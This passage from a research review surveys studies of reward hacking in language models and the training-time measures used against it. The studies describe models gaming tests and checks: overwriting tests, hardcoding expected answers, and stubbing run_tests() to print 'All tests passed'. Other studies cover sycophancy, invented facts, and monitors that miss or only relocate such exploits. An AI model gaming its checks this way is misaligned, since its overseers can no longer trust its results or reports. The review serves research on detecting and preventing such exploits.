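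*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of separating cases in training, using mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. In one maze the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" worked nearly as well as "find the cheese". Ordinary reinforcement learning produced mice that went to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. In a maze that usually put the cheese on a dish, about 1% was enough. These figures don't transfer to language models, but the reason rare cases fail probably does. If separating cases make up 1% of training, an agent that gets all of them wrong still earns at least 99% of the best possible score.

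Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a training method that searches for separating levels. It favours levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so training includes more of those levels. Every version they tested solved the corner maze when only 1% of the original levels were separating. The best version, which could calculate the highest possible score exactly, worked in every maze at every nonzero share of separating levels they tried.

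The method assumes that the reward is correct in the separating cases, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption is a serious limitation when the model exploits loopholes. If a monitor misses an edit to the expected outputs, the attempt gets full reward and its regret is zero, so the search would miss the case the developer needs.

A learner can instead keep several interpretations of its training open and use further feedback to find the one its developers meant. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) learns several possible meanings of ambiguous labels, then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to the coin game, using a proprietary algorithm. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and formed two hypotheses about what had earned points in training.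 A person could then pick the right hypothesis by looking at a picture illustrating each. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a simple policy of always moving right.

A vase robot built this way might show its supervisor a picture of a vase lying broken behind a sofa and ask whether that counts. The supervisor could answer without having caught the robot breaking anything, but the question still has to come up. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of using a limited set of alignment examples to prevent misgeneralization in language models, and found that just mixing the examples into the training data was insufficient.

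The rule "no vases" is especially hard to separate from "no vases when the supervisor will notice" using penalties alone. The supervisor could hide a camera behind the sofa and penalize a breakage that the robot expected nobody to see. That would count against the rule about noticing, but the robot could switch to "no vases when anyone might find out". Every penalty follows a detection, so no penalty can contradict a rule against doing what gets detected. Hidden cameras can make detection harder to predict, which gives a robot following that rule a reason to leave vases alone whenever it is unsure. The supervisor has to create a situation where the robot feels sure that nobody will know, and watch whether it still leaves the vases alone.

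## Whether models learn exploitation as one habit or as many separate tricks

How much a penalty for overwriting tests reduces a model's other exploits may depend on why the model overwrites tests. It may have one general habit of taking whatever shortcut it finds when an honest solution is hard, or it may have learned each exploit separately, as a response to one kind of task. A general habit seems easier to correct, because weakening it would weaken every exploit at once.

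But a penalty could also leave the habit in place and change only which shortcut the model takes, as in Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose the model in the coding case also edited the expected outputs on 5% of hard bugs before the penalty. The effect on those edits depends on what the penalty changed:

| What the penalty changed | Overwrites tests | Edits expected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 40% | 5% |
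| One of several separate tricks | 2% | 5% |
| A general habit, which is now weaker | 2% | 0.25% |
| The choice of shortcut, with the habit as strong as before | 2% | 43% |

If exploitation is one general habit, training can therefore produce either the best outcome or the worst. In the last row, the model still takes a shortcut on 45% of hard bugs. If the exploits are separate tricks, the developer has to penalize them one at a time, but penalizing one doesn't make another more common.

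Researchers have mostly studied this by training a model to use some exploits, rather than to avoid them, and then checking whether it starts using others.

### Exploits that spread to new tasks

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) built *School of Reward Hacks*, a set of short tasks whose prompts reveal a flaw in how the answer will be graded. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, give the example of a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful". Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations in which the assistant exploits such flaws, many of them in tasks unrelated to computers. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, report that the models then exploited unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and used more serious exploits. Only some of the models also became misaligned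 in other ways.

The exploits in the training data were harmless, such as writing a gushing thank-you note. This matters because a model fine-tuned on insecure code might simply learn to do harm. However, every prompt described the flaw in the grading, so the models didn't have to search for it.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied exploits that enter the training data by accident. In each problem, a model must combine some numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model returns two files, one with the problem and its answer and the other with the test. It can pass by solving the problem, rewriting the test, or changing the problem. Given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one trained model failed to find an answer and replaced the test with code that always returned True. Another changed the target to 175, which it could reach. The original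 problem has a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 worked answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, about 1.2% of which were exploits. They fine-tuned smaller models on these answers, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to exploit the test from reinforcement learning alone, but after both stages it exploited the test on 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning, its exploitation rate stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B hardly used the exploits even after training on them.

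The researchers then tested some of the models on HumanEval and LeetCode, two collections of ordinary programming problems. The models could see up to three tests per problem. When asked for a function that adds up squares, Qwen3-8B wrote one that returned 6 for the first visible input, 14 for the second, and 0 for everything else. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of exploits rose from 4% before any training to 41% after reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The final rates on LeetCode, which is harder, were between 10% and 14%.

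Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a disposition to exploit rewards, because training had taught them to override a test but they hardcoded answers on the new problems. The increase is large, but the change of technique is weaker evidence than it seems. Their monitor checked only for hardcoded answers on those problems, so it would have missed most other techniques. The HumanEval prompt was also very similar to the training prompt, with a request for the same two files and a statement that only a passing test would earn a reward. The exploit rate is calculated only over solutions that pass the visible tests, so it would also rise if training made a model worse at honest coding. For example, four exploits among 100 passing solutions give a rate of 4%, but if 60 of the honest solutions started to fail, the rate would become 10% with no new exploits.

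On the arithmetic problems, each model relied on a single technique. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in practically all of its exploits. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead. The models differed in both size and training, so it isn't clear why their techniques differed, but a model can evidently use just one trick to exploit most of the problems it is given.

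An exploit can also remain tied to a cue in the prompt. In another run, Khalifa and colleagues told the model about the loophole in every training prompt, and it learned to use the loophole almost every time, but it almost never did so when they left that instruction out of the test prompts.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that exploits can spread between tasks with much less in common. They trained a model to exploit a flawed scorer in one area and tested it in others. Training on coding exploits alone raised the model's rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) from 36.2% to 58.7%. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only a coding trick. Training on sycophancy also raised its rate of coding exploits, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

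### Knowing an exploit and being inclined to use it

A model will use a new exploit only if it can find it and is inclined to use it. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, measures the two separately. The group assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with a flawed checking program that the exploit can fool. One of the easiest exploits is to insert a particular string as a comment. One of the hardest is to submit code that changes the inputs from which the checker will calculate the right answers.

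EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types, then tested them on the other 13:

| Model | Exploited when asked to look for exploits | Exploited when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |

The two models were about equally able to find new exploits. When not asked to exploit, GPT-OSS 20B still did so about seven-tenths as often as when asked, and Qwen 3 32B less than one-seventh as often. The same examples had given GPT-OSS a tendency to exploit that carried over to new exploits, while Qwen mostly kept to honest solutions unless asked.

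Fine-tuning mainly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. They showed some ability at a few exploits, such as replacing a function with a mock version, only after fine-tuning. In separate reinforcement learning experiments, smaller Qwen 3 models learned to exploit very slowly unless their prompts told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI suspects this has the same cause, an inclination that changes slowly.

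Penalizing an exploit might make a model less inclined to use it but no less able to find others. The model might then behave well in ordinary use but start exploiting again if a prompt invited it to. Asking the model to look for loopholes would show that it can still find them, but not how often it would exploit them unasked.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes exploits learned in four "vulnerability games" as skills that apply to new tasks and can be taught to other models. Qwen 3 32B could also apply its training to new exploits, at least when asked, so the transfer of a skill doesn't establish a general inclination to exploit loopholes.

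### Training on many different exploits

A model that trains on only one or two exploits can memorize them. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to prevent this by using reinforcement learning on varied coding tasks that required different exploits. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5, without telling either model in advance that the exploits existed. They designed one set of tasks so that no single exploit they knew of would always work. GPT-OSS found one that did, by replacing the program that ran the test commands with a dummy that always reported success.

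Both models attempted exploits much more often than before on tasks they hadn't trained on, including School of Reward Hacks and the chess game against an unbeatable engine. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its chain of thought. In a new task testing whether a model would take more processors than it was allowed, the model also did the long calculations before the timed part began, an exploit the researchers hadn't expected.

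But Yudelson and Ivanov found that the habit spread less than they had expected. To cheat in a maze task, a model had to search the file system, find the file that calculated its reward, and see that it could exploit it. The few times a model found the file, it exploited it successfully, but the models often didn't look very hard. In other tasks, the models tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned "a toolkit" of strategies and a slight preference for using them over honest work. They argue that a general drive for reward would have raised exploit rates fairly evenly wherever a model could game its score.

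That argument isn't conclusive, because a model with such a drive might still be bad at finding unfamiliar loopholes. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge this, and add that they may not have trained the models enough. A slight penalty for long answers may also have discouraged searching. And a toolkit of software tricks wouldn't explain why the models also exploited the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks more often than before. The result seems to lie between the two accounts, because the inclination did spread, but most strongly to tasks that resembled the training.

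Wider misbehaviour was much less common. Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially none after reinforcement learning, although both models become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on competitive programming tasks with three exploits. Yudelson and Ivanov report that these models used the exploits consistently, but that broader misalignment appeared only in some models and some training runs.

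### Does training against exploits spread as far?

Training a model against some exploits may not make others rarer, even if training it to use some exploits makes others more common. The model can avoid the penalty by learning a narrow exception, such as not overwriting test files, and keep all its other shortcuts.

A model can respond to a reward for an exploit just as narrowly, by learning only that exploit. A penalty for one exploit, however, competes with the rest of training, where exploits that the monitor misses keep reinforcing the model's inclination to look for more. This pressure can be strong. When Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt partway through training that prohibited all exploits, the exploit rate fell but soon rose again because exploits still earned rewards.

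The starting rate can also make the two directions look different. An exploit rate of 3% can rise by 97 percentage points but fall by only 3. This may partly explain a result in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity while it answered. Steering the model towards reward hacking made it less honest, and steering it away made it more honest by a smaller amount. The paper lists the model's initial rate of lying among the possible explanations.

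Khalifa and colleagues tried penalizing exploits in Countdown-Code. An exploit normally scored 1, the same as a real solution, and they deducted up to 0.75. Even the largest deduction left an exploit with 0.25, more than the 0 for an honest failure. Exploit rates still fell on problems outside the training, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode.

These figures may not show that a penalty teaches restraint that carries over to other tasks. Both figures in each pair come from models that had finished reinforcement learning, one without a penalty and one with it. Before that stage, the model hardly ever used exploits on the arithmetic problems, so the penalty may have only stopped a habit from growing, leaving less of it to spread. The penalized model's 15% on HumanEval was also still well above the 3% from before any training. And the penalty covered every exploit in the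 arithmetic task, so the model could not switch to an unpenalized one there.

Beigi and colleagues trained a detector to recognize exploits in one area, then used it to lower the rewards for suspected exploits in another. A detector trained on sycophancy reduced coding exploits from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on coding reduced them to 19.6%. The sycophancy detector achieved a little under a third of the coding detector's reduction. It did better on needlessly long answers, cutting their average length from 347 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 178. These results show that a detector can recognize unfamiliar exploits, but not that a model trained against one exploit will avoid another, because the detector was also adjusting the model's rewards in the new area.

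Khursheed and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, both against exploits and towards them. To train it against exploits, they taught it a short constitution that included the rule "Never Game an Evaluation". They used synthetic documents, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which another model judged how well gpt-oss-20b's answers followed the rules. To train it towards exploits, they used reinforcement learning on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's coding tasks. They then tested it on School of Reward Hacks and on two sets of coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by exploiting them.

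Training towards exploits raised the rate of exploits from 3% to 38% on one set of coding tasks, but only slightly on a second set and on School of Reward Hacks. Training against exploits lowered the rate on School of Reward Hacks, but on the second set of coding tasks the model used exploits about as often as it had before learning the rule. The effects of both kinds of training therefore varied by task. The rule had its clearest effect on short text tasks, which resembled the conversations used to teach it, and the coding practice had its largest effect on one set of coding tasks.

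Khursheed and colleagues also gave the same exploit training to the models that had learned the constitution. These models learned to exploit the coding tasks, but on the text tasks in School of Reward Hacks they still used exploits only about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same training. A single inclination to exploit could hardly have risen on the coding tasks while staying comparatively low on the text tasks. The researchers then tried rewarding the rule during the coding training by devoting about a quarter of each training step to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, but this did not reduce the coding exploits.

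These results come from one fairly small model, and Khursheed and colleagues taught each version of the constitution only once. Every coding task they used for training was exploitable, which probably made exploitation easier to learn than it would be in ordinary training. Teaching a general rule is also different from penalizing an exploit that a monitor has caught. Neither they nor Khalifa and colleagues penalized just one exploit in a model that already used several and measured what happened to the rest.

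## Penalizing exploits during reinforcement learning

Penalizing one exploit also changes how strongly training reinforces the model's other attempts at the same task. This is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the scores of a model's several attempts at one task.

### How a penalty on one attempt affects the others

GRPO gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward r minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

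A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The change is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

Suppose a model makes four attempts to fix a bug. Attempt A overwrites the tests and attempt B edits the expected outputs, and each earns 3.5 points. The other two are honest failures and earn 0.5 each. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so both exploits have an advantage of +1. Then a monitor flags A, but not B, and a penalty lowers A's reward to 0:

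| Attempt | Reward before | Advantage before | Reward after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: overwrites the tests | 3.5 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.81 |
| B: edits the expected outputs | 3.5 | +1.00 | 3.5 | +1.71 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Honest failure | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.45 |

B earns the same reward as before, but its advantage rises to +1.71 because the rest of the group now scores worse. Yudkowsky argues that a penalty leaves the neighbouring exploit as attractive as it was, but here the penalty makes training reinforce that exploit more strongly.

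If B were a working repair, it would get the same push of +1.71. GRPO uses only the rewards, so penalizing A strengthens whatever else scored well. If the other three attempts had all failed, A would get −1.73 and each failure +0.58, so training would make the model slightly more likely to fail in those ways again. The same penalty can therefore favour another exploit, honest work or giving up, depending on what else the model tries.

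These numbers describe only the direct push on each attempt. They don't show how much of the push against A carries over to B.

Training reinforces an exploit most strongly when few other attempts at the same problem succeed. With rewards of 3.5 for success and 0.5 for failure, a lone success among four attempts has an advantage of 1.73, while each of three successes has only 0.58. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured this effect by training a small model on maths problems with language models as judges. Some judges accepted nonsense, such as a lone "{", as a correct answer. An exploit that the judge accepted had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. Exploitation took hold on only the hard problems in seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, and on only the easy problems in none.

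### A benchmark with one loophole

*Steering RL Training*, a post from a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, compares several ways to stop a model from learning an exploit. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems, with its chain of thought switched off. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but not that it could replace the check by writing its own function with that name. A solution that passed earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting.

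Before this training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09% of its answers. Without any intervention, it learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and afterwards used it on about 79% of test problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function. The test prompts used various names for the function, so the model had learned more than to write "run_tests".

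The researchers then tried penalties and screening with several monitors, running each combination three times:

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% exploits | 0.9% exploits |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 15% on average, with one run learning the exploit | Weaker than the penalty |
| Probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 0% exploits | One run learned the exploit |
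| Language model as judge | Some protection | Two runs learned the exploit |

The perfect monitor had the real test results for each answer. Models trained with this monitor also solved slightly more problems than models trained without the loophole. The researchers hadn't expected this and couldn't fully explain it.

The benchmark contains only one loophole, though. The models found several ways to use it, such as writing a test function that returned immediately or printed results without checking them, but the perfect monitor flagged all of these. The results show that a penalty can stop a model from learning an exploit, but not whether the model would have switched to a different exploit if another loophole had been available.

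### Penalties and screening

Screening leaves flagged attempts out of the update. If the monitor screens out A in the earlier group, B and the two failures remain, and B's advantage is +1.41. Training still reinforces B, but it no longer makes A less likely. If the other three attempts had all failed, their rewards would be identical, and the model would learn nothing from them.

This may explain an odd result from the benchmark. Screening with the perfect monitor removed every exploit from the updates, but the models still replaced the test function more and more often, and the exploit rate rose to 0.9%. The monitor flagged an answer only when its solution failed the real tests, so an answer that replaced the function and also solved the problem kept its full reward.

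Suppose a group contains an exploit and a correct answer, both of which replace the function, and two ordinary failures. The benchmark's penalty was 3 points, so the exploit scores 0.5, the same as a failure. Its advantage is −0.58, which counts against replacing the function, while the correct answer's advantage is +1.73. Screening removes the exploit and leaves the correct answer with an advantage of +1.41, so nothing in the group counts against replacing the function except ordinary chance.

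Screening did less damage than penalties when the monitor was wrong. Penalizing an honest solution discourages everything in it, including good code, while screening only discards the example. With equally accurate monitors, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. But exploits rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run.

Screening can also fail when the monitor flags too many attempts. In one run, the monitor removed over half of the attempts, so the few exploits it missed had a large influence on each update. Correct solutions were rare, so there was little to offset the exploits.

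### Why a less accurate monitor did better

No run learned the exploit with the probe, which was only 80% accurate during training with the penalty, but one run in three learned it with the simulated monitor, which was 90% accurate. The difference in results depends on which mistakes each monitor made.

The simulated monitor gave a random wrong verdict one time in ten, so it missed 10% of exploits. A caught exploit scored 0.5 and a missed one scored 3.5, for an average of

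0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest failure that the monitor didn't flag scored 0.5, so when the model couldn't solve a problem, using the exploit still scored higher on average than failing honestly. A penalty of 4 points would have reduced the exploit's average score to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from honest solutions that the monitor flagged by mistake.

Honest attempts score higher on average as the model gets better at solving the problems. If the monitor wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, an honest attempt averages 0.5 + 3p − 0.3 points, where p is the chance of solving the problem. At p = 0.2, roughly where Qwen3-4B started, honest attempts and exploits both average 0.8 points. At p = 0.35, honest attempts average 1.25. The two options therefore had similar average scores at the start, which may help explain why the three runs ended so differently. The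 average exploit rate of 15% came mostly from the one run that went wrong, so it doesn't describe any of the three well.

Almost all of the probe's mistakes were false alarms on honest work. In each run with the probe penalty, the model produced at most three exploits among roughly 51,000 attempts, so missed exploits can't explain the 20% error rate in those runs. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may detect something that precedes an exploit. That is possible, but a monitor that catches nearly every exploit and has many false alarms could produce the same result. A developer choosing a monitor needs to know both its false alarm rate and its miss rate, because overall accuracy combines them.

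Three runs are also very few. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran each condition ten times and trained for twice as long. They used a probe trained on other kinds of data and a judge whose instructions didn't mention the loophole. With either monitor, most runs still learned the exploit despite the penalty. A probe trained on examples of the exploit itself did suppress it. The original study's probe had also been trained on such examples, so its success probably depended on the researchers knowing which exploit to look for. A model can also learn to exploit an imperfect monitor.

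The size of the penalty mattered too. Wong and colleagues found that penalties worth half the reward for a correct solution didn't reduce exploitation. With that penalty, a caught exploit still earned 2 points, four times the reward for a failed attempt without an exploit. When they doubled the penalty's weight and made the penalty proportional to the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving mostly wrong answers. A developer who looked only at the exploit rate might mistake that collapse for success.

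### Permitting the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting gives the model permission to use the exploit during training and removes that permission afterwards. A model that exploits a loophole with permission is following its instructions, so it may not learn to do the same without permission. The method is meant to make the exploit depend on permission that users won't give.

*Steering RL Training* tested several such prompts. One told the model that its only objective was to pass the tests. Another asked it to exploit any loopholes it saw, so that researchers could find faults in the training problems. The researchers also tried adding an explanation of the loophole to these prompts.

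Some runs had low exploit rates after the prompt was removed, but others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt combined the instruction to pass the tests with an explanation of the loophole, but it also did the most harm to the model's coding. A developer can write that explanation only if they already know the loophole. According to the post, explaining the loophole also gives up much of the method's benefit for generalization.

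The researchers tested only whether giving a model permission to use one exploit keeps it from using that exploit without permission. Even a low exploit rate afterwards wouldn't show that the model had learned what tests are for. At best, the method preserves whatever restraint the model had before training.

### When honest work rarely pays

A model can also abandon an exploit without being penalized and return to it later. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed this in two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a coding setup adapted from the Qwen3-4B benchmark. They chose models from before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became standard in training, so that earlier practice wouldn't affect the results.

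For about the first ten steps, the models replaced run_tests() in many attempts with tests they had written. The solution failed those tests, so the exploit earned only 0.5 points. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly but seldom succeeded. After about 25 steps, they went back to replacing the function, this time with code that checked nothing and printed a message such as "All tests passed." This earned 3.5 points and soon dominated training. The same pattern appeared in five runs of each model.

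Wu and Tang's result looks like relocation, but nobody penalized the first exploit. It failed because the models wrote tests that their own code couldn't pass. The second exploit also used the same loophole, so a monitor that flagged any replacement of run_tests() would have caught both. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about penalties. It is still relevant because GRPO calculates advantages only from rewards, so an exploit that fails and scores 0.5 gets the same advantage as one that a penalty has reduced to 0.5.

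Wu and Tang suggest that the period of honest work taught the models what would pass, which helped them find the better exploit. They didn't test this directly. The models may instead have found by chance a version that printed a message, and training then reinforced it.

Wu and Tang have stronger evidence that scarce honest rewards caused the return to the exploit. On an easier set of problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never went back to the exploit, but Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. They then capped how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to the exploit. The problems stayed the same, so the change in timing can't be due to easier problems offering fewer opportunities to exploit.

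Wong and colleagues found a similar effect with Qwen3-4B. They compared a hard set of problems, of which the model could initially solve 20%, with an easier set, of which it could solve 49%. Without a monitor, the model learned the exploit in every run on the hard set and in 60% of runs on the easier set. Exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set.

The same conflict can arise outside programming. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, the version of the benchmark presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, adds medical conversations in which training partly rewards sycophancy. According to Wong and colleagues, each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is right half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for repeating a patient's wrong diagnosis.

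A model that always agrees with the patient earns 1 point on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half, for an average of 0.75. Ignoring any half points earned by chance, a model that disregards the suggestion has to be right about 75% of the time to do as well. Wong and colleagues call sycophancy suboptimal because correct answers earn more. That is true for a model that knows the answers, but agreeing may still score higher for one that often doesn't.

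Their simplest probe monitor didn't reduce sycophancy at all. They then made the monitor more sensitive, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and used screening instead of penalties. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, but performance fell by 1.2 points. Using a stronger language model as the judge, with a penalty, reduced sycophancy by 23.2 points without that drop in performance.

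The improvements didn't all work well in a third task, where the model was rewarded for writing detailed biographies and exploited this by making up facts. The improved judge reduced this by 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. An earlier abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that exploitation fell from 70–100% to 0%. The November version claims only that some interventions returned exploitation to its level before training. The researchers didn't check in any of these tasks whether penalizing sycophancy or invented facts also made the model less likely to tamper with tests.

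### Blocking one exploit when others are available

Lyu and colleagues came closer to testing relocation. Their model could fool its judge with any of 14 kinds of nonsense answer, including a lone bracket, a claim that the answer had been proved, and text imitating a system message. The model hardly ever produced these by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples that included them. They then predicted which exploit would take over, using a quantity they call exposure:

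exposure = how often the model produces the exploit × how often the judge accepts it

If the model gives a certain nonsense answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, 2% of all attempts earn an undeserved reward this way. In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure.

The researchers repeated two of those runs with a rule that stopped the winning exploit from earning a reward. In both runs, a different exploit took over, and the rule delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 training steps. The new exploit was the one ranked second by exposure in one run and third in the other, where answers claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the solution.

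The second-ranked exploit in that run imitated a system message, and the judge accepted it 30% of the time. GRPO favours an answer only if it scores above the group average, and the judge accepted 26% of the model's answers overall, so this exploit received little reinforcement.

These runs support the argument that a model moves to another exploit when one is blocked, but they also suggest that the "nearest" exploit is one the model already produces and the scorer already accepts. A developer looking for the next exploit would do better to check for these than for the one most similar to the blocked exploit. However, there were only two runs, and fine-tuning had already given the model the alternatives. The rule also only withheld the reward for the blocked exploit, with no further penalty.

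Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) kept adding rules for much longer in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings, each with its own regulations, and based 32 of them on real rules whose loopholes were later closed. A model proposed strategies, such as ways to travel as cheaply as possible under an airline's ticket conditions, and a simulator scored the outcome. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a patch to the rules in the prompt. Any later strategy that violated a patch scored zero.

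In the settings based on real rules, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the historical patches had closed. Without training, the same model found 43% when the researchers showed it a growing list of patches, so training made the search more effective. In five settings, the researchers ran 100 rounds instead of ten. The best scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes. Some later strategies used the same basic trick as earlier ones, reworded to comply with the patches.

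Liu and colleagues also multiplied the settings' existing penalties by as much as 20. This delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. Yudkowsky's argument predicts this result when developers add prohibitions without changing the goal.

Their training encouraged this outcome more than an ordinary penalty would, because strategies that beat the best score so far earned a bonus. A model that stuck to an honest strategy would miss that bonus. A language model simulated the strategies' outcomes, so the strategies might not work in the real world.

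Frequent updates to the penalties can still help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that looks for new exploits during training and adds penalties for them. The researchers used it on counselling and creative writing, where the main reward came from a reward model trained to predict people's preferences. Without the penalties, patterns that the reward model scored highly spread to most responses. Adding the penalties allowed training to continue for longer and produced better responses. Retraining the reward model on the discovered exploits didn't prevent exploitation.

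The method can penalize an exploit only after it appears in the model's output, so it still responds to new exploits one after another. It may succeed anyway if it catches each new exploit while it is rare, before training has reinforced it much.

### Penalizing what exploits have in common

A developer could avoid chasing each new exploit by using a training signal that doesn't depend on a list of them. To preserve the model's original understanding of the task, *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalizes changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, while leaving its answers free to change. Across three tasks, this kept exploit rates below 3%, while ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

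Wu and Tang instead looked for a signal of shortcut-taking inside the model. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. In one pair, the first sentence was a proposal to close support tickets without fixing anything, because the metric rewarded closures, and the second was a proposal to fix the underlying problem. They used 60 pairs to find the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence. This difference, the "shortcut direction", also separated the two kinds in the other 20 pairs.

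They then measured how strongly each coding attempt activated the shortcut direction. The average activation rose with the exploit rate during training. Similar directions for deception and evaluation awareness matched the exploits less closely, which suggests these models represented the exploit more as an easy way to score than as deception.

Wu and Tang's best method reduces an attempt's reward when its shortcut score is above the average for its group. If z is the number of standard deviations above that average, the new reward is

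r′ = r × (1 − α × σ(z))

where α sets the strength of the penalty and σ is a function that rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. Suppose a successful exploit, worth 3.5 points, has a shortcut score one standard deviation above average. With α = 1, it keeps 0.94 points, still more than an honest failure. With α = 2, its reward falls to −1.62. This fits the sharp drop in Phi-4-mini's exploit rate, from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

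| Model | Exploit rate without the method | Exploit rate with it | Problems solved without it | Problems solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 99.9% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 78.9% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 5.1% |

The researchers measured the share of problems the models solved without access to the tests. Models trained without the loophole solved 15.2% and 6.8%, so the method recovered most of the lost ability. Wu and Tang chose α using Phi-4-mini, so Llama is the fairer test. A simpler version that subtracted α × z from the reward left exploit rates of 64.8% and 47.8%. With α = 2, the exploit in the example would still keep 1.5 points.

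The paper's description of the shortcut score can't be right. It describes taking the score from the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, but all the attempts in a group share the same prompt, so they would all have the same score and none would be above average. The score must depend at least partly on the attempts themselves. The formula with α = 2 should remove the reward from any honest solution with an above-average shortcut score, yet the method hardly affected coding ability in models trained without the loophole. The result needs replication before a developer relies on it.

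The shortcut direction came from sentences about support tickets, surveys and other topics unrelated to code, so it might detect exploits that no developer has listed. That would make it a better candidate for teaching restraint than a monitor for overwritten tests. But Wu and Tang tested only the run_tests() loophole, so they couldn't see whether the penalty would have kept the models from using a different one.

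## Training on near-copies of a failed test

After its Claude models failed a safety test, Anthropic trained models on examples very similar to that test and on examples quite unlike it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how the models then behaved on the test and elsewhere.

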